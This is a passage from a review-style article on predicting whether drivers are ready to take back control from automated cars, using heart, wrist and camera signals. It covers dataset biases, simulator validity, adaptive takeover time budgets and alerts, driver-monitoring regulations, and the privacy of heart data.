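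The electrodes sometimes lost contact, and the researchers released only the stretches without interruptions. They warn that the discarded parts may come from moments when the driver was moving more. Drivers move more during a takeover, so a predictor trained on the released recordings will learn from cleaner signals than a car would receive, particularly at that moment.

### When the signal goes missing

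A loose watch strap has much the same effect as a bad electrode, because the sensor slides and outside light gets in. In *DrowsyDG-Phys*, Wang, Li and colleagues measured how gaps in the data affect their network, which detects drowsiness from heart, skin and breathing signals. On one dataset, it was 81.8% accurate with complete signals, but only 54.8% accurate after they replaced a quarter of the data with zeros. That is far worse than calling every driver drowsy, which would have been 75.6% accurate.

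Random noise did less harm, and accuracy was still 64.3% at the highest level tested. Filling a gap with zeros is especially harmful because the network treats them as real readings. The researchers recommend checking the quality of each signal and either giving less weight to unreliable ones or postponing the decision.

Some drivers will leave the watch at home or let its battery run out. A car could fall back on electrodes in the steering wheel, but *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* points out that these require drivers to keep one or both hands on the wheel for a long time, which defeats the purpose of an automated car. Another fallback is the camera-only system in *Efficient Mixture-of-Expert for Video-based Driver State and Physiological Multi-task Estimation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), developed with 42 people in a simulator.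 It estimates drowsiness, mental load and pulse from video, but it assumes that the driver's face is largely visible, which may not be the case when the driver is bent over a phone.

Wrist movement is also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. *Inattentive Driving Detection Using Body-Worn Sensors* combines wrist accelerometers with heart data to detect inattention and drowsiness on long, dull drives. The researchers expect the method to work less well on other kinds of drives, because overtaking and turning involve so many different wrist movements. An automated car would do most of that steering itself, but its bumps would still affect the accelerometer readings.

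### Sleepiness is the best-tested case

Heart data have done better on the road at a slower task, detecting sleepiness. In *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, Lu, Karlsson and colleagues (2022) fitted 43 people with consumer chest bands. Each person drove on real roads four times, manually and with partial automation, both rested and short of sleep. They rated their sleepiness every five minutes, and a classifier learned to separate the alert periods from the sleepy ones.

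Using only heart rate variability, the classifier ranked a sleepy period above an alert one 76% of the time. Adding how long the person had been driving and whether it was day or night raised this to 88%. Partial automation hardly changed the relationship between heart rate variability and sleepiness, so a heart model built for manual driving may also work in partially automated vehicles.

The improvement came from two facts that any car's clock can supply. Comparing the full model with one that uses only the clock would show how much the chest band adds. Sleepiness also builds up over many minutes, so a heart sensor has time to average out its errors, but the attention of a driver reading a phone can change several times in one of those five-minute periods. Salvati, d'Amore and colleagues (2021) also studied slow changes in *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance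 Journeys*, checking a pulse-based detector against how much of the time drivers' eyes were closed. Neither study predicts how a takeover will go.

### Drivers unlike the training sample

Most people in these datasets are young, except in TD2D. Nobody in PhysDrive was over 41. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time in the pooled studies, but heart rate variability, one of the inputs, generally declines with age. A model trained on students could misclassify a 70-year-old's normal heartbeat as a sign of strain.

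Medication and illness can make heart rate unrelated to a driver's mental state. Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and several heart conditions, slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up. A pacemaker may control the heart rate itself. Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between beats irregular whatever the driver is doing. Because high variability normally suggests rest, a model could wrongly classify a driver with this condition as calm.

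Optical sensors get a weaker pulse signal from darker skin, because it absorbs more of the light. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PhysDrive can't show how well cameras work across skin tones, because its drivers were mostly of East Asian descent. Some of their camera methods also discard every pixel outside a fixed range of colour and brightness before passing the rest to the network. That range could exclude dark skin in a dim car.

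A model's average accuracy can hide poor results for some drivers. If a model is 90% accurate for nine-tenths of drivers and 60% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is 87%. The drivers it predicts poorly may also be the most vulnerable in a crash. Researchers would have to recruit enough of these drivers to report their results separately.

### What a personal baseline can fix

A car can correct for some of these differences if it has a record of its driver's resting pulse and how much that pulse normally varies. The resting pulse alone isn't enough. If a hard task raises most people's pulse by 10 beats a minute but raises it by only 4 in a driver on beta-blockers, a model that requires a rise of 6 will miss that driver every time. This kind of correction wouldn't help with a measurement that atrial fibrillation has made meaningless.

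The baseline can be wrong. Heart rates in Alrefaie's experiment were highest at the start of the session, so five minutes of recording before a drive may reflect nervousness rather than a resting heart rate. A new prescription or a fever would also make last month's baseline out of date. Repeated readings over weeks would be more reliable, and a watch could easily collect them.

Training a whole model on one driver is harder because bad takeovers are rare. Data from a driver's own earlier trips helped in Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues' wristband study, but that model was learning to recognize states that occur on every trip. If a car issued one takeover request a week and 13% went badly, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, it would record one bad takeover about every two months, and real drivers would presumably have fewer. A car can soon learn its owner's resting pulse, but it will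 need other drivers' data to learn how pulse relates to bad takeovers.

Borrowing from other people works less well when they took part in a different experiment. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) warns that a model trained on one cause of drowsiness may not recognise others. DrowsyDG-Phys addresses this by training on three datasets and testing on a fourth. During training, it learns to represent examples with the same label similarly, even when they come from different datasets, and to represent "drowsy" and "awake" examples differently. It ignores examples whose labels look doubtful. In the table, the constant guess and the two middle scores are for a dataset not used in training. The last column is for an easier test, on new drivers from a dataset that was used in training.

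| Cause of drowsiness in the test dataset | Constant guess | Best rival method | DrowsyDG-Phys | New drivers, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin temperature and carbon dioxide | 50% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| Lack of sleep | 51% | 72.1% | 77.6% | 90.0% |
| Mental fatigue | 65% | 74.2% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Monotony | 76% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 92.7% |

The method scored 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method, but its score fell by roughly 10 points on average on an unfamiliar dataset. On monotonous drives, it scored only 6 points higher than always guessing the same answer.

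Even these gains need some discounting. The researchers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on the test dataset, which leaks information about the answers. Three of the eight scores in the last two columns also conflict with other figures in the paper. Overall accuracy has to lie between the accuracy on drowsy drivers and the accuracy on alert ones. For mental fatigue, the paper reports 62.4% and 73.7%, so its overall figure of 76.3% is impossible if all three come from the same predictions. The share of drowsy cases implies an overall accuracy nearer 70%.

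None of the four datasets comes from ordinary driving on real roads. The 10-point loss therefore comes from moving between controlled experiments, and the loss could be larger when moving from an experiment to real traffic.

### Where simulators and roads agree

A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same numbers as the road. It has only relative validity if the numbers differ but the same factors raise and lower them. If every driver took over 30% faster on the road than in the simulator, a predictor could still rank drivers correctly, but a cut-off chosen in the simulator would be wrong.

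Researchers had people drive a Tesla Model S on the road, repeating a simulator task as closely as possible. The distributions of the times drivers took to switch to manual control and back correlated strongly with those from the simulator. This supports using simulators to study how people resume control in routine conditions. However, the correlation could be strong even if all the times were shorter or longer on the road, and results from a calm drive are weak evidence of how drivers would respond in an emergency.

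Wei (2025) found that professional drivers rated two lane-guidance systems similarly in an advanced moving simulator and in a real car. But these ratings were of the car's behaviour, so they don't show whether a predictor based on the driver's behaviour would also perform similarly in both settings.

The manufacturers' reports on real cars and the pooled studies differ most clearly in average takeover time, which was less than half as long in the real cars. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were expecting trouble, so the comparison can't show whether real danger makes people faster.

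In a doctoral dissertation on simulator validity, Czaban observes that most validation studies have concentrated on driving performance and left physiological stress responses largely unexplored. This is a problem for a predictor that uses heart signals, because a driver who knows that the lorry on the screen can't hurt anyone may steer much as they would on a real road while their heart responds quite differently.

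People also often feel sick when they look down at a screen in a moving car, which a fixed-base simulator can't properly reproduce. *Still fit to drive?* (2024) describes a test-track experiment on how car sickness affects takeovers, with 33 participants. It used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives while participants believe the automation is driving. Nausea can also change heart rate and sweating, so a predictor trained on people in a stationary simulator might classify it as fear or effort.

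### A road trial for heart and hands

No published trial appears to have tested whether heart and hand signals predict takeover performance on real roads. The nearest studies each lack something essential:

| Road study | Drivers | Heart signal | Hand movement | Takeover outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 43 | Yes | No | No |
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
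| Dogan and colleagues | 18 | No | No | Smoothness |
| de Castro and colleagues | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| ADAS-TO | 364 | No | No | Yes, without requests |

BATON also records real takeovers without a heart sensor. A proper trial would record real takeovers with heart and wrist sensors, and its most important comparison would be between a model trained on gaze and the road scene and one trained on the same data plus heart and wrist data. Researchers should test both models on new drivers, using only data from before the takeover request or the driver's first movement.

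The trial would have to be large. In Du and colleagues' experiments, heart and skin data together added 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. If the two models disagreed on one takeover in ten, researchers would need about 1,250 takeovers for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. That means 250 drivers with five takeovers each, or more drivers if each driver's takeovers tend to be similar. If a tenth of the takeovers went badly, those 125 would be enough to estimate the share of bad takeovers that a model detects to within about 9 percentage points.

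Those 250 people should include older drivers, people with a range of skin tones, and people with heart conditions or on relevant medication. They should wear their own watches, along with a chest ECG to check the watches' heart rate readings. A motion sensor on each wrist and another fixed to the car would let the software distinguish a reaching hand from a jolt caused by a pothole. When the researchers measure accuracy, they should include trips on which the watch was loose or missing, since excluding them would show only how well the system works when drivers wear the watch properly.

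Researchers could measure the outcome by recording the time to the driver's first deliberate input, then time to collision and lane position for at least ten seconds afterwards, which would cover most of the settling that Gruden and colleagues measured. They should analyze each driver's first takeover separately, because it is the only one the driver makes without practice.

The hardest part of testing on real roads is the danger. No ethics committee should let researchers put a stopped car in front of someone watching a film while travelling at motorway speed. De Castro and colleagues did not submit their study for committee review, on the grounds that it only observed normal driving with minimal risk. Researchers could not use that argument for a trial that distracts drivers and then asks them to take over.

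On public roads, researchers can issue takeover requests when traffic leaves plenty of room and a trained person with a second set of pedals sits beside the participant. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, studied non-critical takeovers in real traffic with a Wizard of Oz car. Researchers should test urgent hazards on a closed track, where they can use a foam vehicle as the stopped car. Participants on a track will guess that something is about to happen, and anyone who has given properly informed consent will half expect it on the road too.

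Drivers may not respond to a takeover request even when they expect one. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports an experiment that the German vehicle-testing company ran with Dresden University of Technology. Four people made no attempt to take manual control, and DEKRA called for more real-world trips under experimental conditions. Failures like these are the most important data for training a predictor, and a trial that makes every takeover easy will record very few of them.

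Long-term recording of everyday driving can capture dangerous takeovers without researchers having to cause them. In ADAS-TO, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after 142 unstaged takeovers. If volunteers in similar cars also wore watches and agreed to a cabin camera, researchers could record heart rate and hand movement during such takeovers.

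## Using a readiness estimate in the car

A car with a readiness estimate still needs a rule for acting on it. It could issue the takeover request earlier, change the alert, restrict the non-driving task, keep some control during the takeover, or slow down and stop. An estimate that is good enough for one of these actions can be dangerous for another, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

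| Action | Cost if the driver was ready | Cost if the car misses an unready driver | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request earlier | Lost reading time, and requests that look like false alarms | Too little time to manoeuvre | Takeover time to within a few seconds |
| Strengthen the alert | A startled or annoyed driver | A late response or none | Somewhat better than the base rate |
| Restrict the task | An interrupted film | A driver absorbed in a task when the request comes | Very few false alarms per hour |
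| Keep partial control | Steering that resists a deliberate swerve | A weaving car | Correct from moment to moment during the manoeuvre |
| Slow and stop | A stationary car in live traffic | A moving car that nobody controls | Near certainty |

Nobody has measured these drawbacks in traffic, so the last column is a judgement. A 5% risk of a bad takeover may justify a louder chime, but not stopping on a motorway.

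### Giving slower drivers more time

The most detailed proposal is about timing. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, calculate a separate time budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. The researchers set it at 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and at 5.30 seconds when the predicted time is longer.

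Suppose two drivers are approaching roadworks at 100 km/h. A model predicts that one will take over in 1.5 seconds and the other in 5.

| | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 1.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Takeover buffer | 6.35 s | 5.30 s |
| Adaptive time budget | 7.85 s | 10.30 s |
| Distance to the roadworks at the request | 218 m | 286 m |
| Time left after takeover with a fixed 7 s budget | 5.5 s | 2.0 s |

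If the model mistakes the slow driver for the fast one, that driver has 2.85 seconds to change lanes instead of 5.30. The opposite mistake leaves the fast driver 8.8 seconds, which does little harm unless the driver sees nothing wrong and goes back to the phone. Liang and colleagues consider a buffer of one second the minimum for a stable takeover. With a 5.30-second buffer, an underestimate of up to 4.3 seconds still leaves the driver that minimum. But many published networks predict only classes, and a "slow" class with no upper limit doesn't provide a number to put in the formula.

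The rule also has an odd step. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A small error in the prediction can therefore leave a driver with almost a second less.

The buffers come from the Delft experiment, in which every driver had a fixed budget of 7 seconds. After each takeover, drivers used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. The adaptive budgets were closer to what drivers wanted, with an average error 13% lower than that of the fixed budget. Nobody drove with an adaptive budget, so the experiment can't show whether adaptive budgets make takeovers safer.

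Even the 13% may be too high, because the researchers derived the buffers from the same answers they used to test them. They also appear to have used measured takeover times, which a car would have to predict. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might also have matched their wishes better.

Drivers performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. But every driver had 7 seconds in total, so these were the drivers who took over in 1 to 2 seconds. The result may only show that quick drivers, or drivers in light traffic, do better. It doesn't show that slow drivers would improve with more time.

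Takeover time also depends on the time budget the car gives the driver. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) lists an experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, in which average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. A car that adds time because it expects a slow takeover may therefore make it even slower, and a model trained with one budget may be inaccurate with another.

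A car can't lengthen the warning for a hazard it has only just detected. If its sensors first register a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead at 100 km/h, the car will reach it in 5.4 seconds, however ready the driver is. Liang therefore limits adaptive warning times to planned takeovers, such as those for the end of a motorway section, a construction area or severe weather. For sudden hazards, the car has to brake or steer by itself. A readiness estimate could still help determine how much to brake or steer before the driver responds.

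### Matching the alert to the driver

Changing the alert requires less prediction. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) tested early warnings matched to the driver's activity. People playing a phone game got a text message, people watching a film felt the seat vibrate, people reading a book heard a voice, and people in conversation saw a sign projected on the windshield. In a comparison drive, the warnings were audio for every task. The takeover request came about 40 seconds after the early warning and 5 seconds before the hazard.

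The 19 drivers in the analysis, all aged 18 to 32, took over faster and strayed less from their lane with the matched warnings. This is encouraging, but the statistical tests seem to have treated about 450 takeovers as independent when each driver contributed about 24, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. The warnings also came about a kilometre before the hazard, so a car could give them only if it had information about the hazard that far ahead.

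The experiment shows a possible use for hand data. If a wrist sensor or camera recognised that the driver was using a phone, the car could choose the text message as the warning. The experiment offers less support for using heart data, because heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the two kinds of warning, even though takeovers did.

In the thesis *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver’s Cognitive State for Take-over Request*, Umpaipant (2024) varied the strength of the alert for 41 people in a Level 2 simulator. One group got a mild alert when they had no other task and a strong one when typing on a phone. Other drivers got the same alert every time. Umpaipant reports that drivers responded about 1.75 seconds faster with adaptive alerts than with fixed ones.

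The results don't support that description. The 1.75 seconds is the difference within the adaptive group between typing with a strong alert and doing nothing with a mild one. Across all scenarios, the adaptive and fixed groups did not differ significantly. The mild alert told drivers to "stay vigilant" and the strong one told them to take control, so drivers had less reason to act on the mild one. Typing was also always in the last two of the four drives, when drivers had more practice.

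Umpaipant assumed that drivers without a task were attentive and did not measure their state. Azimi and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, suggesting that having no task may be a distinct state of passive monitoring rather than a neutral baseline. If so, a driver whose mind has wandered could get a softer alert. A car needs much better evidence to soften an alert than to strengthen one, because a driver can miss an alert that is wrongly softened, while one that is wrongly strengthened is annoying.

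The best way to hand over control may depend as much on the situation as on the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two user studies in simulated rural and urban settings. It proposes longer time budgets and a head-up display for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and a display lower down for hazards in simple ones. A car could apply that rule using its map and road sensors, without data from the driver's body.

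### Restricting the task, sharing control and stopping

A car could pause a film when the driver's readiness seems low, rather than waiting for a takeover request. This would stop the driver from becoming too absorbed, but the estimate would have to be right for hours at a time. If the car paused the film every twenty minutes for no reason, the driver would probably watch on a phone instead, which the car can't pause. A safer rule would restrict tasks only before a planned takeover, when the driver will have to stop soon anyway.

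Sheem and colleagues propose that the car keep centring itself in the lane during the takeover when their network predicts an unstable recovery. They have not tested this, and their network was least reliable for the erratic drivers who would need the help most. Lane centring could also resist a driver steering around an obstacle, so the driver must be able to override it with ordinary force on the wheel.

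Some Level 2 cars already share steering in a simpler way, letting drivers make small adjustments without switching the system off. This needs no readiness estimate, so a wrong estimate can't cause harm. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Owners with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who choose such cars may differ in other ways.

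Stopping has the most serious drawbacks, and the car hardly needs a prediction to decide on it, because it can ask the driver to take over and wait for a response. An estimate of low readiness might justify slowing down during the wait to give the driver more time, but a lack of response is much better evidence that the car should stop than a fast pulse is.

### How drivers learn to satisfy the monitor

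Drivers change their behaviour once they know what a car measures. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system measured attention only by the twisting force on the steering wheel (The Car Guide, *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*). Drivers could also pass this check by turning a dial or tapping the turn-signal stalk.

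Over the month, 72 reminders escalated, and 16 of those ended with the system locking the driver out. Fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month because drivers learned to respond faster. In a carmaker's records, this would look like improving attention, even though some drivers had learned the timing and stayed distracted between nudges of the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that drivers learn to nudge the wheel when a system counts regular nudges as attention.

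A separate study followed drivers for a month as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. Drivers were also much more likely to check phones or eat with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

A pulse is harder to fake than a nudge of the wheel, but drivers can take off the watch that measures it or rely on the car to compensate for their inattention. If a car gives absorbed drivers three more seconds to take over, some may let themselves become more absorbed. A predictor trained on people in their first hour with the automation would then be used on drivers who behave quite differently.

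Annoyance seems easier to manage. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of owners, found that some of those who had received attention reminders thought them annoying, but the vast majority thought them helpful. A slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been locked out called the lockout irritating. Most respondents still agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. Drivers may be less patient with alerts based on heart rate, because they can't see what they did to cause one. In Pakdamanian and colleagues' experiment, drivers wanted to know why they had received a warning, and four found the matched warnings disruptive, too pressuring or urgent.

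### What cars monitor in late 2026

Cars on sale mostly monitor the driver's eyes and head and the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so they rely on a camera aimed at the driver's face. Other Level 2 systems also check for hands on the wheel. No carmaker appears to use heart signals to decide when or how to return control to the driver.

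There is also little opportunity to use a readiness estimate at Level 3. In *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, St. John and Householder (2026) reported for the Associated Press in October that no passenger car in production had eyes-off technology. Carmakers had discontinued the earlier systems they sold in limited markets.

GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ. To help develop it, hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a 360-degree simulator at GM's technical centre in Warren, Michigan, while staff recorded their heart rate, stress, sweating and gaze. Many volunteers play Candy Crush, which GM finds good at absorbing people, before staff interrupt them. GM also measures how many seconds volunteers need to take full control.

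These measurements can help GM choose an alert that suits most drivers, which is much easier than predicting how one driver will respond on a particular occasion. GM also wants drivers not to take over when the car can handle the situation, which most readiness models don't account for. The AP report doesn't mention any plan to put heart sensors in the production car.

Caradisiac's *Nous avons testé l’IA de Valeo qui lit vos signes vitaux* (2026) describes Make Sense, a project by the French supplier Valeo to read vital signs in the car. The system is already coming into use to meet new rules on children left in vehicles. Detecting a breathing child on the back seat is much simpler than judging whether an adult can take over driving in five seconds.

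### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping in many countries, including those of the EU. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have shown availability within the past 30 seconds. Examples of these criteria include use of the controls, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate head or body movement. If the driver seems unavailable, the car must warn them at once, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. Meeting these criteria shows that the driver is awake and in place, which is a much lower standard than being ready for a particular hazard.

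The same regulation limits the usefulness of the Delft proposal. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, but it normally may not begin stopping until 10 seconds after the request. For a planned event, it must issue the request early enough to finish stopping before the event. At 100 km/h, 10 seconds of travel plus a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes about 374 metres. Covering that distance at constant speed would take about 13 seconds, which is longer than the adaptive budget of either driver in the example. A car that complies could use a readiness estimate to add time for slow drivers, but not to shorten the warning for fast ones.

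| Rules | Apply to | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Two signs of availability in 30 s |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems | Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, with a prompt after at most 5 s of looking away |
| EU Regulation 2019/2144 | New cars in the EU | Drowsiness, and looking away for 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more |
| Euro NCAP | Cars it rates for safety | Long or repeated glances away, closed eyes, an unresponsive driver |
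| US federal standards | – | No requirement to monitor driver availability |

Euro NCAP is a consumer rating programme, so carmakers can ignore it if they accept a lower score. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The NTSB can recommend changes after a crash like the one in San Antonio but can't impose them. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted by St. John and Householder, said there "isn't really much in the way of real regulation" of these systems. Carmakers seek approval state by state, and he thinks it isn't yet clear where GM will be able to offer eyes-off driving.

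None of these rules requires measuring heart rate, skin conductance or any other body signal. The criteria in Regulation 157 are only examples, so a manufacturer could propose another, but the presence of a pulse would be a poor choice because it doesn't show that the driver is awake. Sheem and colleagues want certification to consider how smoothly drivers regain control as well as how fast they react. A regulator could do that by testing the car with a range of drivers, without requiring the car to monitor heart rate.

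### Who holds the heart data

A camera system can process an image and delete it within the car, but data from a watch may pass through the watchmaker's servers and a phone app before it reaches the carmaker, and each company could keep a copy. Heart data can reveal illness, which would interest an insurer or an employer. EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using health data.

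The EU's vehicle safety regulation is stricter about its compulsory drowsiness and distraction warnings. Those systems must not continuously record or keep data beyond what they need, or make it available to third parties. Sheem and colleagues similarly recommend processing all heart data in the car and storing none in the cloud. (Hyundai funded their work and employs two of them.) But if the car deleted readings immediately, a model could not learn a driver's normal pulse, which takes weeks of data. The car could keep a few averages and discard the rest, but even a resting heart rate is health data.

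Deletion also makes it harder to establish responsibility after a crash. Regulation 157 requires a car to record when it issued a takeover request and whether it did so because the driver was unavailable. A stored readiness score would add evidence that could count against the driver or the manufacturer. At Level 2, a low score might support a claim that the driver was negligent. At Level 3, a low score alone isn't evidence of a fault, but it could lead a court to ask why the manufacturer's software rated the driver as unready and still gave only the standard warning.

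A readiness score based on heart rate could also be wrong, as the Ford's assessment of its driver was in San Antonio. A court would need the model's error rate and preferably the signals behind the score, but a system designed for privacy would already have deleted those signals. Carmakers and regulators should decide how long to keep such data, and they should do so before the first disputed crash.

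### A camera alone, or a watch as well

The case for using only a camera is strong. Many cars already have one, the driver can't leave it at home, and it measures the gaze and eye closure that regulators and Euro NCAP look for. It can often see the hands too. In the Michigan data, heart and skin signals added little to predictions based on gaze and the driving situation. Umpaipant recorded heart rate from a wristband and had to discard all of the heart rate data because the signal disappeared when the wrist moved.

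Supporters of wearables point out that cameras fail too. Sheem and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary colour camera failed to find the driver's face in more than 90% of night-time frames, and another in which gaze errors rose by over 25 percentage points when the head turned more than 45 degrees. The night-time figure is less relevant to cameras that supply their own infrared light. Turned heads are a more serious problem because a driver reaching towards the back seat is hard to film and badly placed to take over. But a camera system can treat a missing face as a warning sign without heart-rate data to confirm it.

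A watch is easier to justify for tracking slow changes in the driver's state. Heart data helped to detect sleepiness on real roads, and a watch worn around the clock could give the car data on how the driver slept, which a cabin camera cannot provide. It could also supply a personal baseline from the first minute of a trip. These benefits might justify a watch as an optional addition to a camera, but not as a replacement.

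A carmaker that adds a wearable heart-rate sensor could limit the harm from wrong readings by using heart data only to give the driver more time to take over or to strengthen the alert. At worst, a loose strap or an unusual heartbeat would then make the takeover request earlier or stronger than needed. If the watch were missing, the car would use the camera and its standard warning.
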